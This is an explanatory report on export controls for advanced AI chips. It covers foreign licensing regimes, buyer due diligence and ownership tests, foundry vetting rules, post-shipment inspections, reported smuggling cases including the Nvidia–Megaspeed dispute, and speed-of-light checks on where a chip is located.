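China is the main target of most of these measures, but it also licenses its own exports. Its commerce ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing for the sale of TikTok, the ministry added technology for personalised recommendations and for interactive AI interfaces such as speech recognition. To export a technology in the second group, a Chinese company needs preliminary approval before it negotiates seriously with a foreign buyer, and then a licence once it has a contract.

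China also uses lists of foreign parties. In July 2026 it barred exports of dual-use items to 14 European organisations, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall and a Polish technical university. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) describes the ban as a response to EU sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. The Ministry of Commerce notice, *商务部公告2026年第30号 公布将14家欧盟实体列入出口管制管控名单* (2026), took effect immediately and lets exporters apply for permission in special cases.

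The notice also prohibits organisations and individuals outside China from passing Chinese-origin dual-use items to the 14. A trading company in Dubai that resells a Chinese component to Rheinmetall would break this rule even if it exported nothing from China. Beijing has long objected to American rules that apply abroad in this way.

### The foreign direct product rule

The United States goes further by claiming authority over goods that were never in the country and may contain no American parts. Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR apply to a foreign-made AI chip above the performance thresholds if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory's essential equipment is a product of such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines and nearly every designer uses American software, so the rule covers almost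 all advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies design and TSMC makes in Taiwan.

This only establishes that American rules apply, and the usual tests still decide whether a particular sale needs a licence.

BIS first used the rule on a large scale against Huawei in 2020 and extended it to advanced AI chips in 2022. Foreign companies comply more because they depend on American technology than because foreign courts would enforce the rule. A foundry that ignored it could lose access to the American equipment, spare parts and software that keep its factory running. The rule would not cover chips from a Chinese factory that used no American technology.

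Allies can win some relief from US controls by adopting similar ones. When BIS extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted equipment from countries that already had their own controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. This gives allied governments a reason to legislate, since their companies can then deal with officials in their own country.

### Malaysia and Singapore

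Large volumes of goods pass through ports and airports in Malaysia and Singapore on their way to other countries. Both countries now need American licences for many of their own chip purchases, but how they handle chips that are only in transit is a separate question.

In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit for all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). The government used the catch-all section of its Strategic Trade Act, under which companies must give at least 30 days' notice. It presented the measure as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to its main control list, according to AFP's *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025). A year later, the World Trade Organization notification *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*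 (2026) still described the chips as "unlisted strategic goods".

The directive was a response to concern that traders were using Malaysia to get round American controls, but its legal basis doesn't fit that purpose well. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* that the section covers unlisted items that someone knows or reasonably believes may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Most smuggled chips probably go to ordinary commercial data centres, so a shipper could argue that the section was never meant for them. The phrase "US origin" is also imprecise, since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Even so, the directive gives Malaysian officials a reason to ask for papers and hold a shipment without having to enforce American law.

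Singapore requires permits for strategic goods under its Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which covers exports and some transit and transhipment. It bases its list of controlled goods on the multilateral export control regimes. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, a trade minister, told Parliament that Singapore was not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, though it expected companies to follow them where they applied. He added that under 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue came from products physically delivered to Singapore, although Nvidia billed far more of its sales there. Officials in Singapore may never see a server that a local company buys for delivery elsewhere.

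### One server, three approvals

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells a server with eight H200s to an Indonesian cloud company for its data centre in Jakarta. The buyer has no American parent. The server changes ships at Port Klang in Malaysia.

| Government | Why it has a say | What the parties need |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | The server leaves its territory | An export permit for strategic goods |
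| United States | American technology went into the chips, and Indonesia is a restricted destination | A BIS licence |
| Malaysia | The server changes ships there | A transhipment permit, with 30 days' notice |

Taiwan has an interest in the server even without a special rule for AI, because the server scores at least 82 on the old Wassenaar test, above the limit of 70. BIS treats Indonesia as the destination for the American licence, because the goods only pass through Malaysia.

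Each government decides separately, and a refusal by any of them stops this shipment. If an American cloud company owned the data centre, the shipment would not need a BIS licence as long as someone reported it to BIS, but it would still need the other two permits. If the manufacturer sent the server by direct flight, it would not need a permit from Malaysia. The flight saves a month, so an honest company may well choose it, and a smuggler may too. Malaysia's permit therefore does more to keep smugglers from using Malaysian ports than to keep them from getting the chips.

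### Use of a hosted model

Outside the United States, none of these governments appears to require an export licence for the use of a hosted model as such. The EU's broad definition of electronic export comes close to covering it, but a customer who queries a hosted model receives an answer, not a copy of the program. The EU's main software entry for AI computers does not cover ordinary models either, because it applies to programs specially designed to develop or produce the computers, and a model only runs on them. China's rules on public chatbots apply to services for people inside China and are not export controls.

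A French provider can therefore normally open an account for a customer in Shenzhen without an EU export licence. But if its model told that customer how to make a controlled chip, and the details were not already public, the provider might have exported controlled technology, just as if an engineer had emailed the same instructions. Checking the customer's identity would not reveal such an export, because it depends on what the model wrote.

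## Finding out who the buyer is before a sale

The parent-company test and the Entity List are useful only if the seller knows who owns the buyer. Suppose a Californian supplier receives an order for 1,000 servers, each with eight H200s, from a data-centre company in Dublin. BIS treats Ireland as a favoured partner, so the destination alone does not trigger a licence requirement. Whether the supplier can ship depends on who owns or controls the company and what it plans to do with the 8,000 processors.

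A careful supplier collects the buyer's documents, screens the names against government lists, traces the ownership and considers whether the order makes sense for that kind of company. It clears up anything odd, then sells, refuses or applies for a licence. Much of this comes from guidance and good practice rather than a fixed legal procedure, but a supplier that skips a step will find it hard to explain later why it suspected nothing.

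### Papers and lists

The supplier usually starts with an end-user statement, in which the buyer gives its name, the address where the servers will run and their purpose, and normally promises not to resell them without permission. A certificate of incorporation, a list of shareholders and a lease for the site help support the statement. For most licensed shipments to China worth more than $50,000, BIS also wants an end-user statement from China's commerce ministry, so American officials rely partly on the Chinese government's word, even though they are trying to keep the chips from its army.

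The next step is to search for the names of the buyer, its owners, its directors and its freight company in the Consolidated Screening List, which combines lists from the Departments of Commerce, State and the Treasury. BIS encourages exporters to check this list and to research unfamiliar customers thoroughly, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance*.

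The consequences of a match depend on the list. Selling to a company on the Entity List generally requires a licence, while nobody may sell controlled goods to a person on the Denied Persons List. The Unverified List covers parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm, and a seller can't use licence exceptions for them. Chinese names can have several English spellings, so addresses are worth checking too. In 2024, BIS began adding some addresses to the Entity List without company names.

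A clean result only means that the government has not listed the party yet. On 23 November 2026, BIS added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, three of them with "Megaspeed" in their names, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). More than a year earlier, American newspapers had reported that officials were investigating a Singapore company called Megaspeed, whose purchases of Nvidia chips are still in dispute. A supplier that only searched the list during that year would have missed those reports.

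### Tracing the owners

The supplier then follows the shareholdings upwards to find the ultimate parent and where it is headquartered. In the November 2026 rule, BIS went further and told data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. This information is often hard to get because a shareholder list covers only one layer of ownership and many countries do not publish the owners of private companies. The supplier may therefore have to rely on a chart that the buyer has drawn.

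BIS's affiliates rule, which is currently suspended, would restrict sales to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50 percent or more. The rule counts owners on the Entity List, owners on a separate list of military end users, and owners under certain Treasury sanctions. BIS modelled it on a long-standing Treasury rule for financial sanctions, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

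Suppose two companies in Dubai are on the Entity List. One owns 40 percent of a holding company in Cyprus and the other owns 15 percent. The holding company owns 60 percent of the Dublin buyer, and Irish investors own the rest.

The two listed companies together own 55 percent of the holding company, so under the affiliates rule BIS would treat it as listed too. Its whole 60 percent stake in the buyer then counts, so the buyer is also restricted. Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* describes this as the calculation "resetting" at each level. Multiplying the stakes would give only 33 percent (55 percent of 60 percent), too little to restrict the buyer. Banks do multiply when they look for beneficial owners. By that method, someone who owned all of the larger Dubai investor would have 24 percent of the buyer (40 percent of 60 percent), just under the 25 percent at which a bank must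 record an owner.

None of these companies has its headquarters in a place under a US arms embargo, so a buyer that the 50 percent test would restrict passes the headquarters test. A different buyer can fail the headquarters test and pass the 50 percent test.

| Who owns the Dublin buyer | Headquarters test | 50 percent test, if in force |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted company in Shenzhen owns all of it | Licence needed | Not restricted |
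| Two listed companies in Dubai own most of the Cypriot holding company, which owns 60 percent | No licence needed | Restricted |
| A listed company in Shenzhen owns all of it | Licence needed | Restricted |
| A listed company in Shenzhen owns 30 percent and an Irish family owns the rest | No licence needed | Not restricted, but a red flag |

The headquarters test treats every company based in China as a possible route to the Chinese state, even those with no record of wrongdoing. The 50 percent test concerns only parties that the government has singled out, but it applies to them in any country. Both tests are weak on the minority stake at the bottom of the table. An investor with 30 percent of the shares may be able to choose the chief executive, but Kharon notes that the affiliates rule is based on ownership, not control.

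### The suspended affiliates rule

The case for the affiliates rule is that a listed company can set up a new subsidiary much faster than the government can list it. BIS first suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade agreement with China. The suspension applies to affiliates in every country, as Thompson Hine points out, so it also benefits subsidiaries of listed Russian companies.

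On 9 November 2026, the day BIS's extension of the suspension to January 2027 took effect, China's commerce ministry extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The timing suggests that what happens in January will depend more on trade talks than on new evidence about diversion.

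BIS estimated that suspending the affiliate ownership rule would save exporters about 245 licence applications in the first year, according to Thomson Reuters' *BIS suspends 50 affiliate ownership rule one year*. That number doesn't measure the rule's full burden, because it leaves out the work of tracing the owners of customers who turn out to be unrestricted. It may also be low because BIS expected many sellers to drop customers who would need a licence instead of applying for one.

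Some affiliates are still risky customers while the rule is suspended. A subsidiary that acts as a front for its listed parent is probably still helping to break the law, and BIS encourages sellers who know of such a connection to make sure that the goods are not really for the parent. Missing ownership information is currently a reason for caution. If the rule returns, a seller who knows that a listed party owns part of a buyer will have to find out the percentage, and will need a licence if it cannot.

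### Whether the order makes sense

The supplier should next compare the order with the business that the buyer describes. A server with eight H200s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 of these servers need about 10 megawatts before cooling. A genuine data-centre company can show a contract for that much electricity. If the buyer has only a floor of an office building, the servers are going somewhere else. This is one of the better checks available because a power company or landlord can confirm the answer and has little reason to lie, but it cannot establish who will use the computing power.

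BIS's *Know Your Customer Resources* lists warning signs for exports in general, such as a buyer who is reluctant to discuss the end use or who wants a product without knowing how it performs. On 13 May 2025, BIS published guidance on the diversion of AI chips. BIS told suppliers to be wary of customers who had never bought advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the US controls began, and of data centres that could not show they had the power and cooling to run the chips. It also advised suppliers to check when a customer was founded and who owned it, and to get written assurances about the end use.

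Most warning signs have possible innocent explanations, and the supplier has to find out whether one applies.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer will not discuss the end use | It is protecting a commercial secret | A confidential statement with details of the site |
| The buyer declines installation and maintenance | It has its own engineers | The engineers' names and experience |
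| A freight company is the final destination | It is combining several shipments | The final address and a contact there |
| The buyer bought no AI chips before October 2022 | It is new to a growing market | Its investors, staff and existing customers |
| The data centre lacks power or cooling | Builders have not finished it | A power contract, building permits and a visit |

The test based on October 2022 is crude. Demand for AI computing has grown enormously since then, so many honest data-centre companies would fail it. A new company that also declines maintenance and pays well above the market price deserves far more suspicion than one that is only new.

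If the answers are satisfactory, the supplier can go ahead. It should keep a record of what it learned, since the EAR require exporters to keep transaction records for five years. If doubts remain, it can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. For a large order from an unknown customer, though, applying for a licence will often be better, because officials may have intelligence that no supplier could obtain.

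### What counts as knowledge

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains that several prohibitions apply only when the seller has "knowledge", including the controls on weapons-related uses and the ban on going ahead with a sale despite knowing that a violation has happened or is about to happen. Under the EAR, being aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it. Officials can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning the facts.

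Suppose a salesperson notices that the Dublin buyer's technical contact signs emails with a Shenzhen address. The contact may be a contractor helping to build the Irish site, and if the buyer can prove this, the concern is resolved. But if the salesperson deletes the emails and ships the servers, BIS can treat the deletion as evidence of knowledge. Without this principle, a supplier's best defence would be to ask as few questions as possible, because anything it learned about its customers could only be used against it.

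A mere possibility of diversion doesn't meet the standard, because any buyer could resell a server. The regulations don't attach a number to "high probability", so people can disagree about a buyer with several weak warning signs.

BIS can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed export without proving that the exporter knew a licence was necessary, an approach a federal appeals court upheld in 1993 in *Iran Air v. Kugelman*. So if a forged shareholder list hides the Dublin company's Chinese parent, the supplier may still have broken the rules, though careful checks would count strongly in its favour when BIS decides on a penalty. Criminal punishment, which can reach 20 years in prison, requires a wilful violation.

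### Chips made to another company's design

Checking buyers is harder for a foundry than for a supplier of finished servers, because a foundry manufactures chips that other companies designed and may not know how powerful they will be. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a chip made by TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, which was on the Entity List. The design reportedly came from Sophgo, a Chinese company that had ordered chips from TSMC. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

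In January 2025 BIS explained why a foundry might miss such a case. The customer can misstate a chip's performance, the contract may prevent the foundry from studying the design, and the foundry may be unable to determine the performance even from the full design file. The customer can also order modest chips and have another company package several together. Until then, the relevant red flag applied to products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed its performance limits.

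The 2025 rule therefore shifted the burden of proof. A foundry that makes a logic chip with a "16/14 nanometre" or more advanced process must presume that the chip is a data-centre AI chip in the upper control group. The rule originally gave foundries three ways to overcome this presumption.

The simplest option was for the foundry to work with a trusted designer. BIS approved 33 designers at the start, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. Other designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries could count as "authorised" if they had no parent company in a place under a US arms embargo and gave the foundry information to pass to BIS. Under the 2025 rule, since 13 April 2026 a designer has had to apply for approval to count as authorised, and that status lapses 180 days after the designer applies.

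The foundry could also package the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and confirm that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The last option was for one of 24 approved packaging companies to package the chip and confirm the transistor count. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each piece of silicon by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. A piece of 250 square millimetres, at 100 million transistors per square millimetre, has about 25 billion and is under the limit. If the customer puts two of them in one package, the total is 50 billion and the presumption stands, which is why BIS cares who does the packaging. The method is rough, but the foundry can use it without trusting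 the customer's description of the chip.

For each authorised designer, the foundry must also complete a customer-vetting form and report to BIS every quarter. The form covers whether the designer is a genuine business, whether any party is on a government list, and warning signs such as an unusually high price. An unresolved "yes" answer on the form is a red flag.

Under the November 2026 rule, designers can no longer use either route based on counting transistors if they are in a country where AI chips need a licence, or if their ultimate parent has its headquarters in one. These countries include China and the five that the same rule added to the licence requirement, including Singapore. The Korean trade journalist 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in South-East Asia and dividing an AI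 chip into parts that each fall below the limit.

A start-up in Singapore can still seek approval from BIS, but a Chinese designer apparently cannot, because the 2025 rule barred companies with headquarters or a parent in an embargoed country from the approved list. A Chinese designer's foundry would need a licence even for a phone processor with 20 billion transistors. Wang and Li reported in *Taiwan OSAT firms set to benefit from TSMC's enforcement of BIS whitelist* that TSMC had told Chinese designers to use approved packaging companies for their advanced chips, but that arrangement no longer overcomes the presumption.

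The change closes a gap, since a shell company can describe its products falsely and BIS could not vet every small designer in the region. But it burdens companies making chips for phones and cars, for which the transistor limit was a fairly good test. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, and 이 reports concern that they and Samsung's foundry will lose business. BIS could have kept the limit for designers with a long record of harmless products and concentrated its attention on newcomers.

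### How well company checks work

Nobody has published an experiment in which researchers try to buy AI chips through fake companies. The closest large test was of firms that create companies for clients. It is relevant because chip suppliers rely heavily on the documents these firms produce.

In *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies without revealing the owners. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 incorporation firms in 182 countries, and varied the content at random. Some emails came from apparently harmless customers, and others from people whose background suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules on identifying owners, and others offered extra money for secrecy.

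The researchers counted a firm as fully compliant if it asked for certified identity documents, such as a notarised copy of a passport. In 48 percent of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in places known as tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules made no clear difference, even when the email referred to penalties, but offering to pay extra made firms less likely to ask for certified documents.

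The study has limits as evidence about chip sales. The researchers measured replies to a first inquiry, so some firms might have demanded papers before completing the deal. Many firms never replied, which could mean they were suspicious or just busy. Company law has also changed since the study. A supplier with an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars can afford to send someone to Dublin to check on a buyer, but a firm that sells companies for a few hundred dollars probably can't.

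Even so, the results are discouraging for any check that relies on documents. If incorporation firms often don't know who their clients are, a chip supplier can learn little about who owns a company from a genuine certificate of incorporation. The effect of the extra payment also matters because smugglers can offer a seller more than the usual price. Reminders had little effect, which suggests that publishing more guidance will not do much by itself.

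Official registers of company owners help only if someone verifies the entries. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness analysed Britain's public register and found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two. Britain began requiring company directors and owners to verify their identities in November 2025. That should remove many obviously false entries, but a person who passes the identity check can still hold shares on someone else's behalf.

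### How far down the chain a manufacturer must look

Nvidia sells many of its processors to server makers, which may sell the servers to distributors, which sell them to data centres. Each company may check its own customer carefully and still know nothing about the final user. Under the knowledge standard, a manufacturer that sells in good faith to a reputable server maker is not usually responsible if a buyer it doesn't know diverts the server three sales later.

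Critics in Congress think manufacturers benefit too much from this distance. In 2024 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined why American chips kept appearing in Russian weapons, and criticised AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments for how they supervised distributors. A member of the House later wanted the government to enforce the Biden-era rule on foundries so that chip makers would "conduct adequate due diligence on their customers", according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. The argument continued at a Senate hearing on Nvidia in December 2026.

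The manufacturers reply that they already screen their direct customers and forbid illegal resale, and that they cannot follow every product through companies they do not control. Some chips in Russian weapons were old stock or second-hand. Nvidia has also argued that smuggled processors are a poor basis for a data centre, because it does not support or repair them. Manufacturers also worry about losing legitimate customers. SIA (2025), commenting on the foundry rule, told the Commerce Department that about 70 percent of the American industry's revenue came from overseas and that companies spent roughly a fifth of revenue on research.

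The reply is persuasive for cheap components but much less so for AI servers. Texas Instruments sells billions of chips, many for less than a dollar, and tracing each one would cost more than the chip is worth. An AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, weighs more than 100 kilograms and needs a specialised building. AI servers also have far fewer buyers, and the manufacturer often helps the larger buyers design their networks and install software. The lack of official support may put off a cautious company, but it will not stop one that has no legal way to buy the chips.

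Manufacturers could require server makers and distributors to report the final buyer and site for every large order, and could stop supplying those that refuse. Distributors may object that the manufacturer could then take their customers, but an independent company could hold the names and release them only for compliance checks. The EU already uses contracts to control resale. Since March 2024 it has required exporters of certain sensitive goods to forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in many non-EU countries. An exporter can end the contract if the buyer breaks this rule, but only if someone notices the breach.

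## Checking chips after delivery

Buyers who break a promise not to resell rarely report it, so governments send officials to check. BIS calls such a visit an end-use check. It carries out a pre-licence check before deciding on a licence, to confirm that the buyer is a real business, and a post-shipment verification after delivery, to confirm that the goods are where they should be.

### What an inspector does

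Suppose BIS licenses 500 servers, each with eight H200s, for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. A BIS specialist later searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky deliveries, picks this one, and gets approval for a check. The specialist notifies the Malaysian government, the company or both, and the American embassy helps set a date. An export control officer, a BIS official who works abroad, usually makes the visit, though BIS can also send agents from the United States.

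At the site, the officer has to account for the servers and confirm that the company uses them as the licence allows. Here that would mean counting the machines, comparing their serial numbers with the shipping papers, and checking that the company running them is the one named on the licence. The officer then recommends one of three ratings, which a supervisor confirms or changes. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) explains what should follow each rating.

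| Rating | What the officer found | What BIS should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The goods are there and the use is permitted | Nothing |
| Unfavourable | Signs of diversion or another violation | Add the parties to an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Add the parties to the watch list and nominate them for the public Unverified List |

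An unfavourable rating brings closer scrutiny of the buyer's later orders, and agents may use it to build a case, but it is not itself a penalty. Harsher measures can follow. In September 2025, BIS added 32 parties to the Entity List, some of them for evading end-use checks, according to Export Compliance Daily.

Many visits are inconclusive. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 38 ended in an unfavourable rating and 94 in an unverified one. A locked door may mean that the buyer is a front company, or that a business has moved. Even a favourable rating deserves some caution if the buyer knew the date in advance, because the buyer could have borrowed servers for the day.

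### When the host government refuses

American officers need permission to enter a foreign building. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits under a 2004 understanding, and at times it has stopped arranging them. In response, BIS announced in October 2022 that if a host government blocks a check on a company for 60 days, BIS can put that company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving it to the Entity List.

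This policy is hard on an honest company, which can lose access to American goods because of something its government did. But it also gives the company a reason to complain to the ministry, and it seems to have worked. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 62 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022 and 238 the year after. The end of China's pandemic travel restrictions probably explains part of the increase.

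### How much the checks cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Officers stationed abroad made about 88 percent of all the checks, or roughly 1,620. Axios (2025) reported that there were only 12 such officers in June 2025. At that staffing level, each would average about 135 checks a year, on top of their other work with foreign governments and companies.

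BIS has since expanded. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. He asked for $301 million for enforcement in fiscal year 2027, up from $122 million. GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for working out how many staff it needs, so it is hard to judge whether 65 is the right number.

In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 shipments to China and Hong Kong for verification, out of nearly 1.8 million exports. That ratio, about one in 10,000, is a slightly unfair measure because the total includes all kinds of goods, most of them harmless.

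BIS does not say how many of its checks concerned AI chips, so they can be compared only roughly with chip exports. In October 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell processors in about a year, a figure that counts the two pieces of silicon in each processor separately. The usual count would be three million, enough for 375,000 servers with eight processors each. If a third of these went abroad, that would be 125,000 servers in a year, compared with 1,786 post-shipment checks on products of every kind.

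Chips are easier to inspect than you would expect from these numbers, because they sit together in large buildings. One visit can cover all 500 servers near Kuala Lumpur, and BIS could probably visit every large foreign data centre that uses American chips. A server that never reached the data centre named in its papers is a harder problem, because an inspector who goes there learns only that it is missing.

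More officers would not fix every problem. The inspector general found that 99 of the 642 verifications selected for China and Hong Kong over five years were still open, and that nobody had carried out 23 of them. In 13 other cases BIS had not put Chinese parties with bad results on its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the computer system could not alert them to overdue checks. The goods in the 23 missed checks were worth $1.75 million in total, about the price of a few AI servers, but the same staff and software would have to handle checks on much larger orders.

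The audit on Russia found problems at the selection stage too. One specialist looked for suspicious shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Most of those interviewed did not know or use BIS's targeting guidelines. Specialists searched millions of records largely by hand.

### How smugglers get round the checks

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in South-East Asia. BIS describes it as the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. One of the men was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, the American company that made the servers. Prosecutors allege that the group filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers for auditors to count, and used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels so that they could move them. The men face up to 20 years in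 prison if convicted.

If the allegations are true, the smugglers had planned for the kind of inspection described above. An auditor who only compares labels with a list will approve a metal box with the right label. It would be safer to choose some machines at random, switch them on and read the serial numbers stored in the processors.

Hao Global, a company in Texas, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, and the owner faced up to ten years in prison. They had used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 processors in about seven months. Prosecutors said that others in the same network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. A post-shipment check had little chance of stopping this scheme, because BIS uses export records to choose which shipments to check, and these records described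 the goods as something else.

In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the heaviest recent penalty for diversion, for sending chipmaking equipment through South Korea to SMIC, the Chinese chip manufacturer, without the licences it needed. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the roughly $126 million of equipment. Kessler pointed to such cases as proof that companies could no longer treat penalties as a cost of doing business. This is plausible for a large American manufacturer with a lot to lose, but a front company in South-East Asia can close before regulators fine it.

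### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Manufacturers also inspect their customers. The most prominent dispute about smuggling concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that split off from a Chinese games business. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. American officials were investigating whether some of them had gone on to China. Nvidia replied that its staff had visited several of Megaspeed's sites and had found a small commercial cloud, which the export rules allowed, and no reason to suspect diversion.

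An inspection like this, even if honest, can fail to rule out diversion. To do so, Nvidia would have needed to match every processor Megaspeed had bought with one in a rack, and it has not published such a count. A full count would also not show whether Chinese customers were renting the processors over the internet, which was often legal at the time. BIS was evidently not reassured, since three of the companies it added to the Entity List in November 2026 had Megaspeed in their names.

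In May 2025, Nvidia chief Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. When he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers were moving computers built with Nvidia's chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). But he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and was strengthening its safeguards. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

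Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the executive is a Chinese asset. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, questioned Huang's credibility and called for Nvidia's board members to be subpoenaed, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

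Much now depends on what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed, and when. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia denies knowing of any diversion, and that a Republican senator has demanded the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned the company. Because knowledge includes being aware that diversion is highly probable, a specific warning would make later sales to Megaspeed much harder to defend, while a vague one might change little.

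Huang may not remember enough to settle the matter. In a closed interview with House investigators two days before the hearing, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' count in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The head of a company that size could honestly be unaware of much about one customer, so the letters will probably be better evidence. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

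### How many chips smugglers have moved

Any total for smuggled chips has to be inferred from the smuggling that people have noticed. In June 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had entered China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they relied heavily on public reports of smuggling and had to judge how much those reports had missed.

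A month later the Financial Times concluded that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors had reached China in three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade. It also reported that a server with eight B200s sold there for roughly $490,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 processors. At the same rate, a full year's total would be about 65,000 processors.

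That is less than half of the CNAS middle estimate, partly because the newspaper gave a minimum based on sales it could trace, while CNAS tried to include sales that nobody had seen. The chips had also changed. A B200 has more than twice the total processing performance of an H100, the main chip smuggled in 2024, so 65,000 B200s have about as much computing power as 140,000 H100s. The match is partly luck, since one quarter may not represent a year and smugglers sold a mixture of models, but it shows that counting chips can be misleading.

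The Super Micro case suggests that the lowest CNAS estimate is too low. At the same price per server, the $2.5 billion in alleged sales would cover about 5,000 servers with 40,000 processors, four times that estimate for the whole trade in 2024. The price is approximate and not all the alleged sales were in 2024, but they would involve only one network.

### Measuring distance by the speed of light

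A chip could also help to prove where it is. An inspector's computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the answer, while the server measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

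Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The data centre near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, is well within that distance. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer, however good its connection.

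In practice the limit is tighter, because signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light. A round trip of ten milliseconds then puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. An inspector who wants a guarantee should still use the full speed of light, since a smuggler might send part of the signal by radio.

The test can show that a chip is where it should be, but it can rarely prove that a chip has been smuggled. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because a smuggler can delay an answer but cannot make it arrive early. A slow reply could mean that the chip is in China or that the network is busy. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be in either Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen, and the inspector has to repeat the test or try a different landmark. A chip that never answers may be in a smuggler's warehouse, or it may be broken.

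The signature matters as much as the timing, because without it a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Anyone who copied the secret key out of the chip could do the same, so the method is only as secure as the hardware that protects the key.

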